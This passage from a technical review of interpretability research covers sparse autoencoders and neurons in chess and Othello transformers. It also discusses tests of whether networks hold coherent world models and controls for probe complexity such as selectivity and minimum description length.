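|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Player to move can capture en passant | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Player to move has a queen | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Player to move may still castle | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
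| Some piece is pinned | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Player to move has a fork | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

The most impressive result is for en passant, a pawn capture that is legal only on the turn after an opposing pawn advances two squares and lands beside one's own. The network's training text does not mark when the capture is available, yet the autoencoder's features identify it with an F1 score of 0.92, compared with zero on the untrained network. The perfect score for check is less remarkable because chess notation marks a check with a plus sign. The score for the queen shows almost nothing about training. The linear probes also did badly on pins and forks, so the network may not represent these properties linearly, or at all.

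### Where the labels come back in

Computing these scores requires labels, although training the autoencoders did not. Coverage uses labels only to pick out one feature and a threshold. Board reconstruction depends on them much more, because its rule needs a table recording whether each feature is precise enough for each property. With 4,096 features and the 128 Othello properties, that table has over 500,000 yes-or-no entries, while linear probes for the same properties have about 66,000 weights. The table is far less flexible than its size suggests, because a fixed rule sets each entry separately. Still, a reconstruction score of 0.95 shows that someone who knows the board can assemble it from features learned without labels, not that unsupervised training alone recovers it.

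The researchers also chose the list of properties, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge. A feature for something chess players have no name for would get no credit.

Without such a list, though, good dictionaries are hard to tell from poor ones. The usual measures are how many features are active at once and how well the network still predicts when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. Dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 features did equally well on these measures, but the larger ones scored higher on the board metrics. Researchers who study language models often have only the usual measures, because they have no board to check against.

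An autoencoder should be most useful for finding properties that nobody had thought to probe. In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) looked for one such property in Othello-GPT, the *stability* of a disc, which means that no later move can flip it. They found features with an AUROC above 0.8 for stability, mostly in the second to fourth layers, and argue that autoencoders give more robust insight than linear probes.

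The evidence for this is thin. The stability features varied between training runs, and Du and colleagues accept that the features may respond to simpler arrangements of discs on edges and in corners. This is plausible because their definition first counts corner discs as stable, then edge discs beside a stable disc, and finally interior discs with stable neighbours on all sides. The researchers also had to define stability and label the boards before they could find the features, and a probe could have used the same labels.

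Their comparison of the two methods has another weakness. For autoencoders, they mapped the squares that the best features classify, but for probes, they mapped the squares whose probe directions resemble the weights of individual MLP neurons. The autoencoder maps have a clearer structure, but the two sets of maps show different things.

### Features that no simple rule describes

Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, asked what share of an autoencoder's features people can describe. The network played Othello on a 6 by 6 board, and 99.62% of its top-ranked moves were legal. Zhang trained the autoencoders to preserve the network's predictions, and at least 99.3% of top-ranked moves were still legal when the autoencoders' reconstructions replaced the original activations. For each feature, Zhang then fitted a decision tree, a short series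 of yes-or-no questions about the game, to predict when the feature was active.

The share of features that matched a tree with an F1 score above 0.99 fell from 35.8% in the first layer to 6.8% in the sixth and last. It fell more steeply, from 58.1% to 1.8%, for *transcoders*, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. More powerful classifiers helped little, and Zhang concludes that the main obstacle was the list of questions, which could not adequately describe 13–20% of the features.

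A lossless reconstruction shows that a dictionary has kept the information in the activation, but many dictionaries can do that. In the example of the two neighbouring squares, both dictionaries reconstructed the activation perfectly, but only one matched the way the network stored the discs. The nearly lossless reconstructions Zhang cites therefore don't prove Zhang's claim that the features without a clear meaning must reflect the network's representations and not poor training.

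Interventions are more informative. In six experiments, four on transcoders and two on autoencoders, Zhang changed individual features, such as those for the latest move or the state of a square, and found that these features drive the network's predictions. The view that autoencoders find a network's own variables needs this kind of evidence for many more features than anyone has tested by hand.

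### The claim that neurons need no untangling

Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this impression was mostly wrong. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped produce some of the original evidence for polysemantic neurons.

The evidence that most individual neurons are hard to interpret had looked strong. In 2023, Anthropic's rater gave the median neuron in a small language model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable. With newer models and tools, Cammarata now estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main function. About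 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

On this account, many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things began by responding to one thing and then came to respond to others connected with it. One neuron responded first to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters. *Media Monitor* (2026), citing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cats and cars simply responds to a V shape common to both.

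Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis and the 90% as a rough estimate. The estimate depends on how much weight one gives to weak activations and on what counts as one job. The second problem also arises in Othello, where a feature for five white discs in a row could count as one job or five.

Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme reached a related conclusion by examining what neurons do instead of what activates them. An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that is active both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. Although these inputs seem unrelated, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely in both cases. In the cases sampled, a neuron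 contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's because it concerns what a neuron contributes on a given occasion and allows the neuron to be active in many different contexts.

The most detailed measurements come from Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay. They studied a model in which each token passes through only a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. A second model, given short written descriptions of neurons, could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy, because a description that captured only a neuron's general topic could pass. The researchers also accept that some neurons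 are genuinely polysemantic.

inneratom-ai (2026) soon questioned how far the result on weak activations extends. The reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. The share fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, though it stayed well above the 7.8% Tigges and colleagues kept. But the number of neurons needed per token rose with model size, about twentyfold from the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest. Even if every neuron had one clear job, a full account of what the model does with one token would therefore become much longer as models grow.

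Other critics doubt the larger conclusion. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internals.

If neurons are mostly single-purpose, the argument for sparse autoencoders is much weaker. A neuron is more plausibly one of the network's own variables than an SAE feature is, because the network computes the neuron's value and passes it to later layers. The set of neurons also does not depend on a researcher's choice of dictionary size, sparsity penalty or random seed. Neurons also seem to be usable without further training. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons steered language models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons usually detected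 harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than a keyword search.

The evidence from board games is mixed. When the coverage and reconstruction metrics were later applied directly to MLP neurons, Othello-GPT's neurons did surprisingly well, though autoencoders did better. Zhang recounts that Singh and colleagues fitted small decision trees to Othello-GPT's neurons, and that for nearly half the neurons in one layer, a tree explained over 70% of the variance. Zhang attributes the imperfect fit to polysemantic neurons and contrasts it with F1 scores above 0.99 for sparse features. But the two measures are not comparable, because the trees predicted how strongly a neuron was active, while an F1 score depends only on whether a feature was on or off.

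Even if every neuron in Othello-GPT had a single purpose, a researcher would still need a probe for D5 or an autoencoder trained on the residual stream to find the variable for that square's colour. The model represents the board along directions in the residual stream, which has no neurons. Many neurons may each add a small vector that depends on part of a line of discs, so that only the sum of these vectors represents the colour of D5. Each neuron could then have one clear job, but none would be a variable for D5.

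## The view that a decodable state falls short of a world model

Some researchers object that a decodable state is not enough for a world model, which should also treat two histories alike if they lead to the same state, follow the rules by which one state changes into the next, and help with new tasks that depend on the state. An ordinary probe tests none of these properties, because its score is an average over separate positions.

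### Two tests of whether a network tracks the state

Behavioural tests usually check whether a network's top-ranked next move is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified Connect Four to show that passing this test can be weak evidence of a world model. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and any column with space is a legal move. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

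The program's lack of information about the board shows only when one looks more than one move ahead. Suppose each column holds six discs, and column 1 contains three discs on one board and five on another, with space in every other column. All seven next moves are legal on both boards, but playing column 1 twice in a row is legal only on the first. The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that such a sequence exists for any two different states of a finite system, provided the system's description has no redundant states.

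Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this idea. The *compression* test takes two histories that lead to the same state. It samples 30 continuations from the network after the first history and checks whether the network also accepts them after the second. The network accepts a continuation if it gives every move a probability above 1%. A single rejected move fails the pair, and the score is the share of pairs that pass. The *distinction* test takes two histories that lead to different states and looks at the sequences that can follow one history but not the other. It compares the set of such sequences under the network with the true set. Precision is the share of the network's set that is correct, and recall is the share of the true set that the network's set includes.

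Othello-GPT passed both tests when it was trained on random games. It scored 0.98 for compression, with a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 1.00 for distinction. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27 on the same measures. Vafa and colleagues then had each network play whole games, sometimes replacing its move with a random legal one. When they replaced 10% of the moves, the network trained on random games still completed 97% of its games without an illegal move, while the one trained on championship games completed only 5%.

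The championship network's compression score of zero probably exaggerates its failure. A network trained on random games gives all legal moves similar probabilities, usually well above 1%. A network trained on expert games gives bad moves very low probabilities, so a slight difference between two histories can push a legal move across the 1% threshold. The order of the moves may also be evidence about who is playing and what they will do next. The replacement experiment is more convincing because it depends only on the top-ranked move.

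The original Othello-GPT study had already reported more illegal moves and less accurate probes for the championship version than for the other network, although Vafa and colleagues write that earlier measures did not reveal the difference between the two. In Othello, the same network therefore does better on both the behavioural tests and the probes.

### A street map with impossible streets

Results from the two kinds of test differ much more for navigation. Vafa and colleagues trained three transformers on routes through Manhattan, using a street network with 4,580 intersections. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One transformer was trained on shortest paths, another on shortest paths with simulated traffic, and the third on random walks. They then tested whether a linear probe could identify the current intersection from the last layer's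 activations.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Linear probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network provides the strongest evidence because its training routes included all sorts of legal turns, so a preference for good routes cannot explain its compression score. The probe could nearly always identify the intersection, but in half the cases the network treated two routes to the same state differently.

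A pair fails on one disagreement anywhere in 30 long continuations, so a low score might reflect only rare errors. To check this, Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by the network's routes, adding a street to the real map only when a route required it. The reconstructed map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. They then took correct routes, inserted random errors at the network's error rate, and reconstructed a map from those. This second map looked much more like Manhattan, so the network's errors were not just random.

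Detours disrupted the shortest-path network far more than the random-walk network. Forcing a random legal turn at 1% of steps reduced the shortest-path network's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were forced at random.

Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on seating puzzles with three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement, but scored only 0.21 for compression. When two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, GPT-4 often accepted a further statement after one set and rejected the same statement after the other.

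### Why an accurate probe can coexist with these failures

A probe can read the state correctly even if other information also affects the output. Suppose two routes to the same corner produce the activations (5, 1) and (5, −1), where the first number identifies the corner and the second depends on the route. A probe that reads the first number identifies the corner correctly both times. If later layers use both numbers, the network may accept a left turn after one route and reject it after the other. Under the formal definition given earlier, the corner would be a causal world model but not a causally complete one.

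A probe scores one position at a time, while the compression test compares whole continuations. For the random-walk network, the compression score was 1.00 when Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn, and it fell to 0.50 with longer continuations. They also drew the histories for this test from random walks through the streets, so the two shortest-path networks were tested on routes unlike those in their training data.

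In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), Balogh and Jelasity looked for similar failures in chess. They trained 24 networks and played against them with a program that always chose the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. The networks with the largest training sets made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary tests. Yet the program forced an illegal move in 97% of games against a network trained to predict the next move in ten million random games. Against a similar network trained on 16 million human games, it forced one in about 39% of games that began with familiar openings and 86% of those that began with 60 random moves.

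A second program tried to confuse a linear board probe instead. In about 81% of the cases where the human-games network made an illegal move against this program, the move was also illegal on the board the probe decoded. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks the decoded board has no causal role in predicting moves.

That conclusion goes further than Balogh and Jelasity's evidence. They probed only the last layer, where the network may already have finished using the board, and they did not edit the activations. When Karvonen edited the activations of similar chess networks, the networks' moves changed. Balogh and Jelasity also found that the changes that would most improve the probe were nearly perpendicular to those that would most improve the move prediction, but so are most pairs of directions in a 768-dimensional space. Their games do show that a network with an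 accurate board probe can break the rules when an opponent looks for its weaknesses.

### What a network extrapolates from

Kepler predicted the positions of planets by fitting ellipses to their orbits. Newton's laws explained the ellipses and also solved problems that Kepler's ellipses could not. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ask whether a network has taken a similar step. They fine-tune it on a small new task whose answers depend only on the supposed state, then examine how it extrapolates to other inputs. They call this an *inductive bias probe*, because a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extrapolate in one way instead of another. Unlike an ordinary probe, it changes the network's weights.

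Their main example is a transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted held-out orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system's orbits. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor.

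In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. When the predictions came from a simple method with access to the true state, the same search recovered Newton's law every time. The formulas show that the network's predictions do not follow Newton's law, but there is no reason to think the network computes cosines of masses.

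Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute much of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so nothing in the input showed that neighbouring bins were close together. In the trained network, a linear readout of a bin's coordinate from its embedding had an R² of only 0.86, too rough for calculating distances, and therefore gravity, accurately.

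Liu and colleagues trained new networks on simpler orbits, with coordinates as ordinary numbers and some noise added. When a network could use 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. When it could use only two positions, the R² for the force rose to 0.999 and the R² for the ellipse fell to about 0.9. Liu and colleagues call the first a Keplerian model and the second a Newtonian one. The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions, so a network that fails a test for Newton's model may have learned another model that suits its task better.

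This reply relies on linear probes, the kind of evidence the sceptics question, and Liu and colleagues did not repeat the fine-tuning test. The result for two positions is also less surprising than it looks. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is roughly

2 × (current position) − (previous position) + acceleration × Δt².

Acceleration is force divided by mass, so an accurate prediction, combined with the two input positions, already gives the force by simple arithmetic.

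Vafa and colleagues also ran their test on Othello. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned a network on 100 labelled histories, and repeated this with 100 sets of labels. If the network extrapolates from the board, histories that lead to the same board should receive the same prediction, and histories that lead to different boards should receive unrelated predictions. On scales where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for the first property and 0.62 for the second. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84.

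The trained network was especially likely to give similar predictions for different boards that had the same legal moves. The second score was 0.46 for those pairs, compared with 0.63 for pairs whose legal moves differed. Vafa and colleagues suggest that networks recover only enough of the board to work out which moves are legal. They also fine-tuned a network to output the board itself, and the boards it got wrong often still had the correct set of legal moves.

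The second score is a questionable measure of whether a network represents the board. All the test histories came from reorderings of moves that led to one ten-move position, so many of the boards were similar. A network that represented every square separately would tend to extrapolate from one board to similar ones, and this would worsen its score because the labels were random. The first score does not have this problem, and its value of 0.70 suggests that the move order affected the predictions.

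Training on Othello helped considerably on less arbitrary tasks. After fine-tuning to judge which colour had more discs, the Othello-trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. The network had therefore learned something reusable about the board, even if it did not treat each board as a single state.

### A board assembled from local rules

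The way Othello-GPT works out the board is another reason for doubt. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the network probably combines many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. One neuron in the second layer is active when the latest move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", as if the move had captured the discs between A4 and D4. This is sometimes wrong, and later layers must correct it. The rule does not apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board.

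Neurons in later layers detect arrangements that make a particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such arrangements, and about 75% of them belong to a group that the team found a neuron in one of three layers could detect with an F1 score above 0.99. Switching off such neurons in the middle layers slightly lowered the probability of the corresponding move and barely affected the others. The team could not rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm.

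These findings are consistent with the claim that Othello-GPT represents the board. The A4 neuron writes to the same directions that linear probes read, and the edits described earlier show that later layers use those directions. The rules explain how the network computes the board state, and hundreds of special-case rules can still compute it accurately. The near-perfect compression score for random games supports this, because it shows that the separate rules usually give the same result regardless of move order.

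Local rules affect how a network handles unfamiliar positions. A program with one general rule for captures applies it correctly everywhere on the board, but a network with separate rules for different parts of the board may have learned some of them badly, and a test on ordinary games could miss the errors.

A transformer's design makes a general rule hard to use. A person following a game updates the previous board after each move, but Othello-GPT completes most of its board only in the later layers. The early layers at the next move cannot use that board, because attention gives each layer access only to what earlier layers computed. With eight layers and up to 60 moves, the network must largely recompute each board from the moves and partial results. In comments on Lin and colleagues' report, one reader argued that local rules may be close to the best this architecture can do.

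### Detecting broken rules in the activations

In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba looked for traces of the rules themselves. They inserted illegal moves into games to train the legality probes described earlier. The probe that only separated legal from illegal moves reached 89% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.94, against 50% and 0.5 for guessing. The probe that also had to identify the kind of violation reached 78% accuracy, against 25% for guessing.

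Its weakest category was playing on an occupied square. This is odd because such a move always repeats one already in the list, so a simple program could detect it without knowing any disc's colour.

They also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activation travels from one move to the next,

d = ‖h(current move) − h(previous move)‖,

and compares this distance with the average at the same point in legal games. It then compares four steps starting at the suspect move with the four steps before it. Unusually short steps count as a sign of a violation.

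On raw activations, the detector's AUROC was about 0.68. It did best on moves to empty squares that trapped no discs, at 0.76, and worst on moves to occupied squares, at 0.60. At the threshold chosen for raw activations, it wrongly flagged 37% of legal moves. Measuring the distance between SAE feature strengths instead raised the overall AUROC to about 0.75 for the best of eight types of autoencoder, but the distributions for legal and illegal moves still overlapped heavily.

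The detector is evidence that illegal moves change the network's activations in a recognisable way. But Othello-GPT never received an illegal move in training, so the shorter steps may be a response to unfamiliar input in general. Cao, Hindupur and Ba report only a correlation and leave interventions to future work.

The network also generated 1,000 complete games by sampling from its predicted probabilities, and 115 contained at least one illegal move. Its top-ranked move is illegal only about 0.01% of the time, but sampling sometimes picks less likely moves, and the small chance of an illegal move on each turn adds up over a game.

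### State and dynamics as separate achievements

Defenders of the probing results can reply that a network can represent a state without modelling how it changes. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define a world model so that it only has to represent the state, and they leave the effects of actions to later work. On the local-rules account, Othello-GPT has an accurate representation of the board in its activations but no component that takes a board and a move and returns the next board.

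A network that works out each board afresh from the moves can still produce successive boards that change as the rules require. *From States to Dynamics* includes a test of whether decoded boards change this way, using 1,000 positions in which the move played captured exactly one disc. For comparison, Cao, Hindupur and Ba chose another legal move in each position, one that did not capture that disc. The probe's reading of the disc differed sharply between the two cases, in the direction expected from the capture rule. A probe that reads nearly every board correctly should show this difference whether the network updated the old board or worked out the new one from the moves.

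The reply is less useful for predicting how a network will behave in new situations. Nonlinear probes read more than 90% of squares correctly in the championship version of Othello-GPT, but a few unexpected legal moves made the network break the rules. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) points out that there is no agreed standard for testing world models, and that different tests can lead to different conclusions about the same network. Because decoding the board accurately does not guarantee legal play, a researcher who wants to rely on a network's moves needs tests with detours and hostile opponents.

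## How complex a probe may be before it solves the task itself

A probe is itself a trained model, so part of its success may come from what the probe has learned rather than from what the network represents. If an activation contains the information needed to compute an answer, a powerful enough probe can learn to compute it. As John Hewitt remarks in the blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a classifier can learn to recognise dogs in photographs, but nobody concludes that the camera has learned to classify images.

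Many researchers respond by allowing only linear probes. Alain and Bengio also chose them because a linear probe's loss has no local minima, so training cannot get stuck at a poor solution, and the score should be close to the best any linear probe could achieve. But linear probes can memorise too, and they sometimes succeed on networks with random weights. Several groups have therefore devised tests of how much the probe contributes to the score.

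### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a task they could solve only by memorising. They studied part-of-speech labelling with ELMo, a language model with two recurrent layers. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, they drew one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random, with common labels more likely to be drawn. The word kept that label in every sentence, so "run", for example, might always count as a preposition.

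ELMo cannot have learned these labels, because they did not exist when it was trained, and grammar is no help in predicting them. A probe can succeed only by recognising the word from the activation and recalling its label. This is possible because most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences. Hewitt and Liang call this a *control task* and define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

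The table gives their results for ELMo's first layer. A linear probe of rank 10 can use only ten directions in the activation.

| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

From ELMo's representations, a probe with 1,000 hidden units labels the part of speech of 973 out of every 1,000 words correctly, and a linear probe labels 972. When the labels are random and the probes have to memorise them, the figures are 928 and 712. The hidden layer therefore adds one correct label on the real task and 216 on the random one. The larger probe's score is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, because a probe that can memorise so many arbitrary labels could also have memorised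 each word's usual part of speech.

Low selectivity is a warning, but it does not prove that the probe memorised anything on the real task. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3%, compared with 89.0% for a bilinear probe, which is the closest equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words. The one-layer probe scored even higher on the control task, at 93.0%, so its selectivity was negative. When Hewitt and Liang used selectivity to choose new settings for each probe, the one-layer probe fell slightly behind the bilinear probe, at 90.5% against 91.0%, but a probe with two hidden layers stayed ahead at 92.8%. They conclude that ELMo probably holds some information about sentence structure that a bilinear probe cannot extract.

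Selectivity can also change how layers compare. Probes with one hidden layer scored 97.0% on ELMo's second layer and 97.1% on an untrained network that received the same word vectors, so accuracy showed no benefit from training. But selectivity was 8.8 on the trained layer and 1.6 on the untrained network, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network could rely much more on recognising individual words.

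The usual precautions against overfitting do not keep a probe from solving the task itself. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not consistently improve selectivity. Shrinking the probe's hidden layer to 10 units improved selectivity much more, with almost no loss of accuracy.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026), a study of language models, shows how a control can reverse a conclusion. It examines *function vectors*, directions that make a model perform a task when added to its activations. Researchers compute a function vector by averaging the model's activations on prompts with worked examples and subtracting the average on prompts without them. Nadaf trained probes with one hidden layer on six models to test whether the right answer can be read from their activations on tasks where function vectors work.

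On one task, naming the colour of an object, the probes placed the right colour among their top ten answers 82–88% of the time. Control probes trained on shuffled answers scored 88–99%, so the result is not evidence that the models represent colour. There are so few common colours that a list of ten will usually include the right one whatever the object is. On another task, giving the first letter of a word, the probe for one version of Google's Gemma 2 scored 91% and its control only 35%, which is good evidence that the model's activations encoded the letter.

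Nadaf's control measures how well a probe can score by guessing common answers, whereas Hewitt and Liang's measures how well a probe can memorise answers. Nadaf tested the probes on objects absent from their training data, so no probe could have memorised the shuffled answers for those objects.

### Computing the answer from its ingredients

Testing a probe on random labels cannot show whether it computes the property from other information. The extreme case is the probe described earlier, which recovers the list of moves and replays the game of Othello. If that probe were a fixed program, it would do no better than chance on random labels, because it could not memorize them. Its selectivity would therefore be as high as possible, even though the probe itself computes the board state from the moves.

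Real probes may do this on a small scale. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their nonlinear probes often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while linear probes seldom made this mistake. They suspect the nonlinear probe's hidden layer detected signs of a plural and of a proper noun separately and then combined them.

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, found that the activation for a word in a model such as BERT also carries information about the neighbouring words, from which a probe might learn grammatical labels itself. They argue that weaker probes and stronger baselines help to estimate how hard a task is to learn, but reveal little about what kind of linguistic structure the activations encode.

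Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, designed a control for the possibility that a probe solves the task itself. They trained a language model on 500,000 short programs that steer a robot around an 8 by 8 grid. Before each program, the training text showed the starting and final states of five grids, but never the states between instructions. After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of examples.

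Jin and Rinard probed the model's activations as it wrote, looking for the robot's current position, its direction and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. Across these three properties, linear probes averaged 63.2% accuracy, probes with one hidden layer 79.1% and probes with two 82.3%. A sceptic would expect the same rise if the activations held only a record of the instructions so far and the larger probes learned to execute them.

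Jin and Rinard tested whether their probes were working out the robot's states from a bare record of the instructions. They gave the instructions new meanings, so that "turn right" might move the robot forward, and trained fresh probes to predict the resulting states from the same activations. A bare record of the instructions would suit both sets of meanings equally well. The new probes were less accurate, so the activations must be better suited to the real meanings in some way.

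This argument works only if the new meanings are no harder to compute than the real ones. One could run a similar test in Othello by training a probe on the standard Othello-GPT to predict the board under a different capture rule. If this probe matched the ordinary probe's accuracy, that accuracy would be much weaker evidence that the network tracks the board.

### Counting effort as well as accuracy

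Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of training data. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) turns this difference into a score. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have a set of activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, sending a label that the probe assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A label with probability 0.5 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 0.95 takes about 0.07.

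Bob does not have Alice's trained probe, so a fair count must include the cost of conveying it. *Online coding* does this without sending any weights:

1. Alice sends the first few labels without a probe. If there are K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits.
2. Alice and Bob each train a probe on the labels sent so far, with the same starting weights and the same training method, so their probes are identical.
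3. Alice uses this probe to send the next block of labels.
4. They train again on everything sent so far, and repeat until Bob has all the labels.

The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block of labels | activations),

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and each term of the sum uses the latest probe.

For example, suppose Alice has 16 positions in which a square is either black or white, and she can train a probe on activations from network A or network B. After training on all 16 positions, either probe gives the right colour a probability of 0.95, so an ordinary comparison shows no difference. But network A's probe learns faster. The table shows the probability each probe gives to the right colour.

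| Labels sent | Examples learned from | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 2.0 bits | 2.0 bits |
| 3–4 | 2 | 0.6 bits (probability 0.80) | 2.0 bits (probability 0.50) |
| 5–8 | 4 | 0.6 bits (probability 0.90) | 2.9 bits (probability 0.60) |
| 9–16 | 8 | 0.6 bits (probability 0.95) | 2.6 bits (probability 0.80) |
| Total | | 3.8 bits | 9.5 bits |

Sending the labels without a probe would take 16 bits. Network A saves about twice as many bits as network B because a probe can learn the rule for the colour from A's activations after a few examples.

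Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels (%) | Accuracy, random labels (%) | Length, real labels (kilobits) | Length, random labels (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate with random labels than with real ones. This makes sense because a random label depends only on the word, while a word's part of speech often depends on the sentence. But the random labels took far more bits to send, because the probe had to learn each word's label separately.

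The code lengths were also more stable than the accuracies. On the word vectors, eight of ten probe designs were more accurate for the random labels than for the real ones, but the real labels always had the shorter code. The more accurate of ELMo's two layers changed with the random seed, but the first layer always had the shorter code.

A second method, *variational coding*, includes the probe's weights in the code length and removes units that save fewer bits than they take to describe. For the word vectors, it cut the two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 33 and 49 for the real labels, and to 214 and 137 for the random ones. The two methods mostly agree, but they differed on the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. Variational coding gave a slightly shorter code for a randomised ELMo than for the trained model's second layer (54.3 against 56.8 kilobits),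 while online coding gave a shorter code for the trained model (55 against 65).

Description length penalises a probe that has to learn a complicated computation. Unlike control tasks, it therefore offers some protection against a probe that works out the state of the world itself from simpler information in the network's activations. If a probe had to learn Othello's capture rule from examples, the sender would have to transmit many labels uncompressed before the probe became useful. The protection fails if the rule is built into the probe that the sender and receiver agree on at the start, because the method does not count anything they share in advance. Researchers still use online coding. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for instance, describes a version that updates the probe after every ten examples.

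### The frontier between accuracy and complexity

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, argue for using many probes of different complexity instead of choosing one. They train the probes on the same activations and keep those that no other probe beats on both accuracy and simplicity, which together form the *Pareto frontier*. A researcher can compare two networks by their whole frontiers or by the area under each.

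Suppose complexity runs from 0 to 1 and three probes have complexities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, with accuracies of 0.60, 0.90 and 0.85. The most complex probe is off the frontier because the middle one is simpler and more accurate. The best available accuracy is 0.60 for complexities between 0.1 and 0.4, and 0.90 from 0.4 to 1, so the area under the frontier is 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.72.

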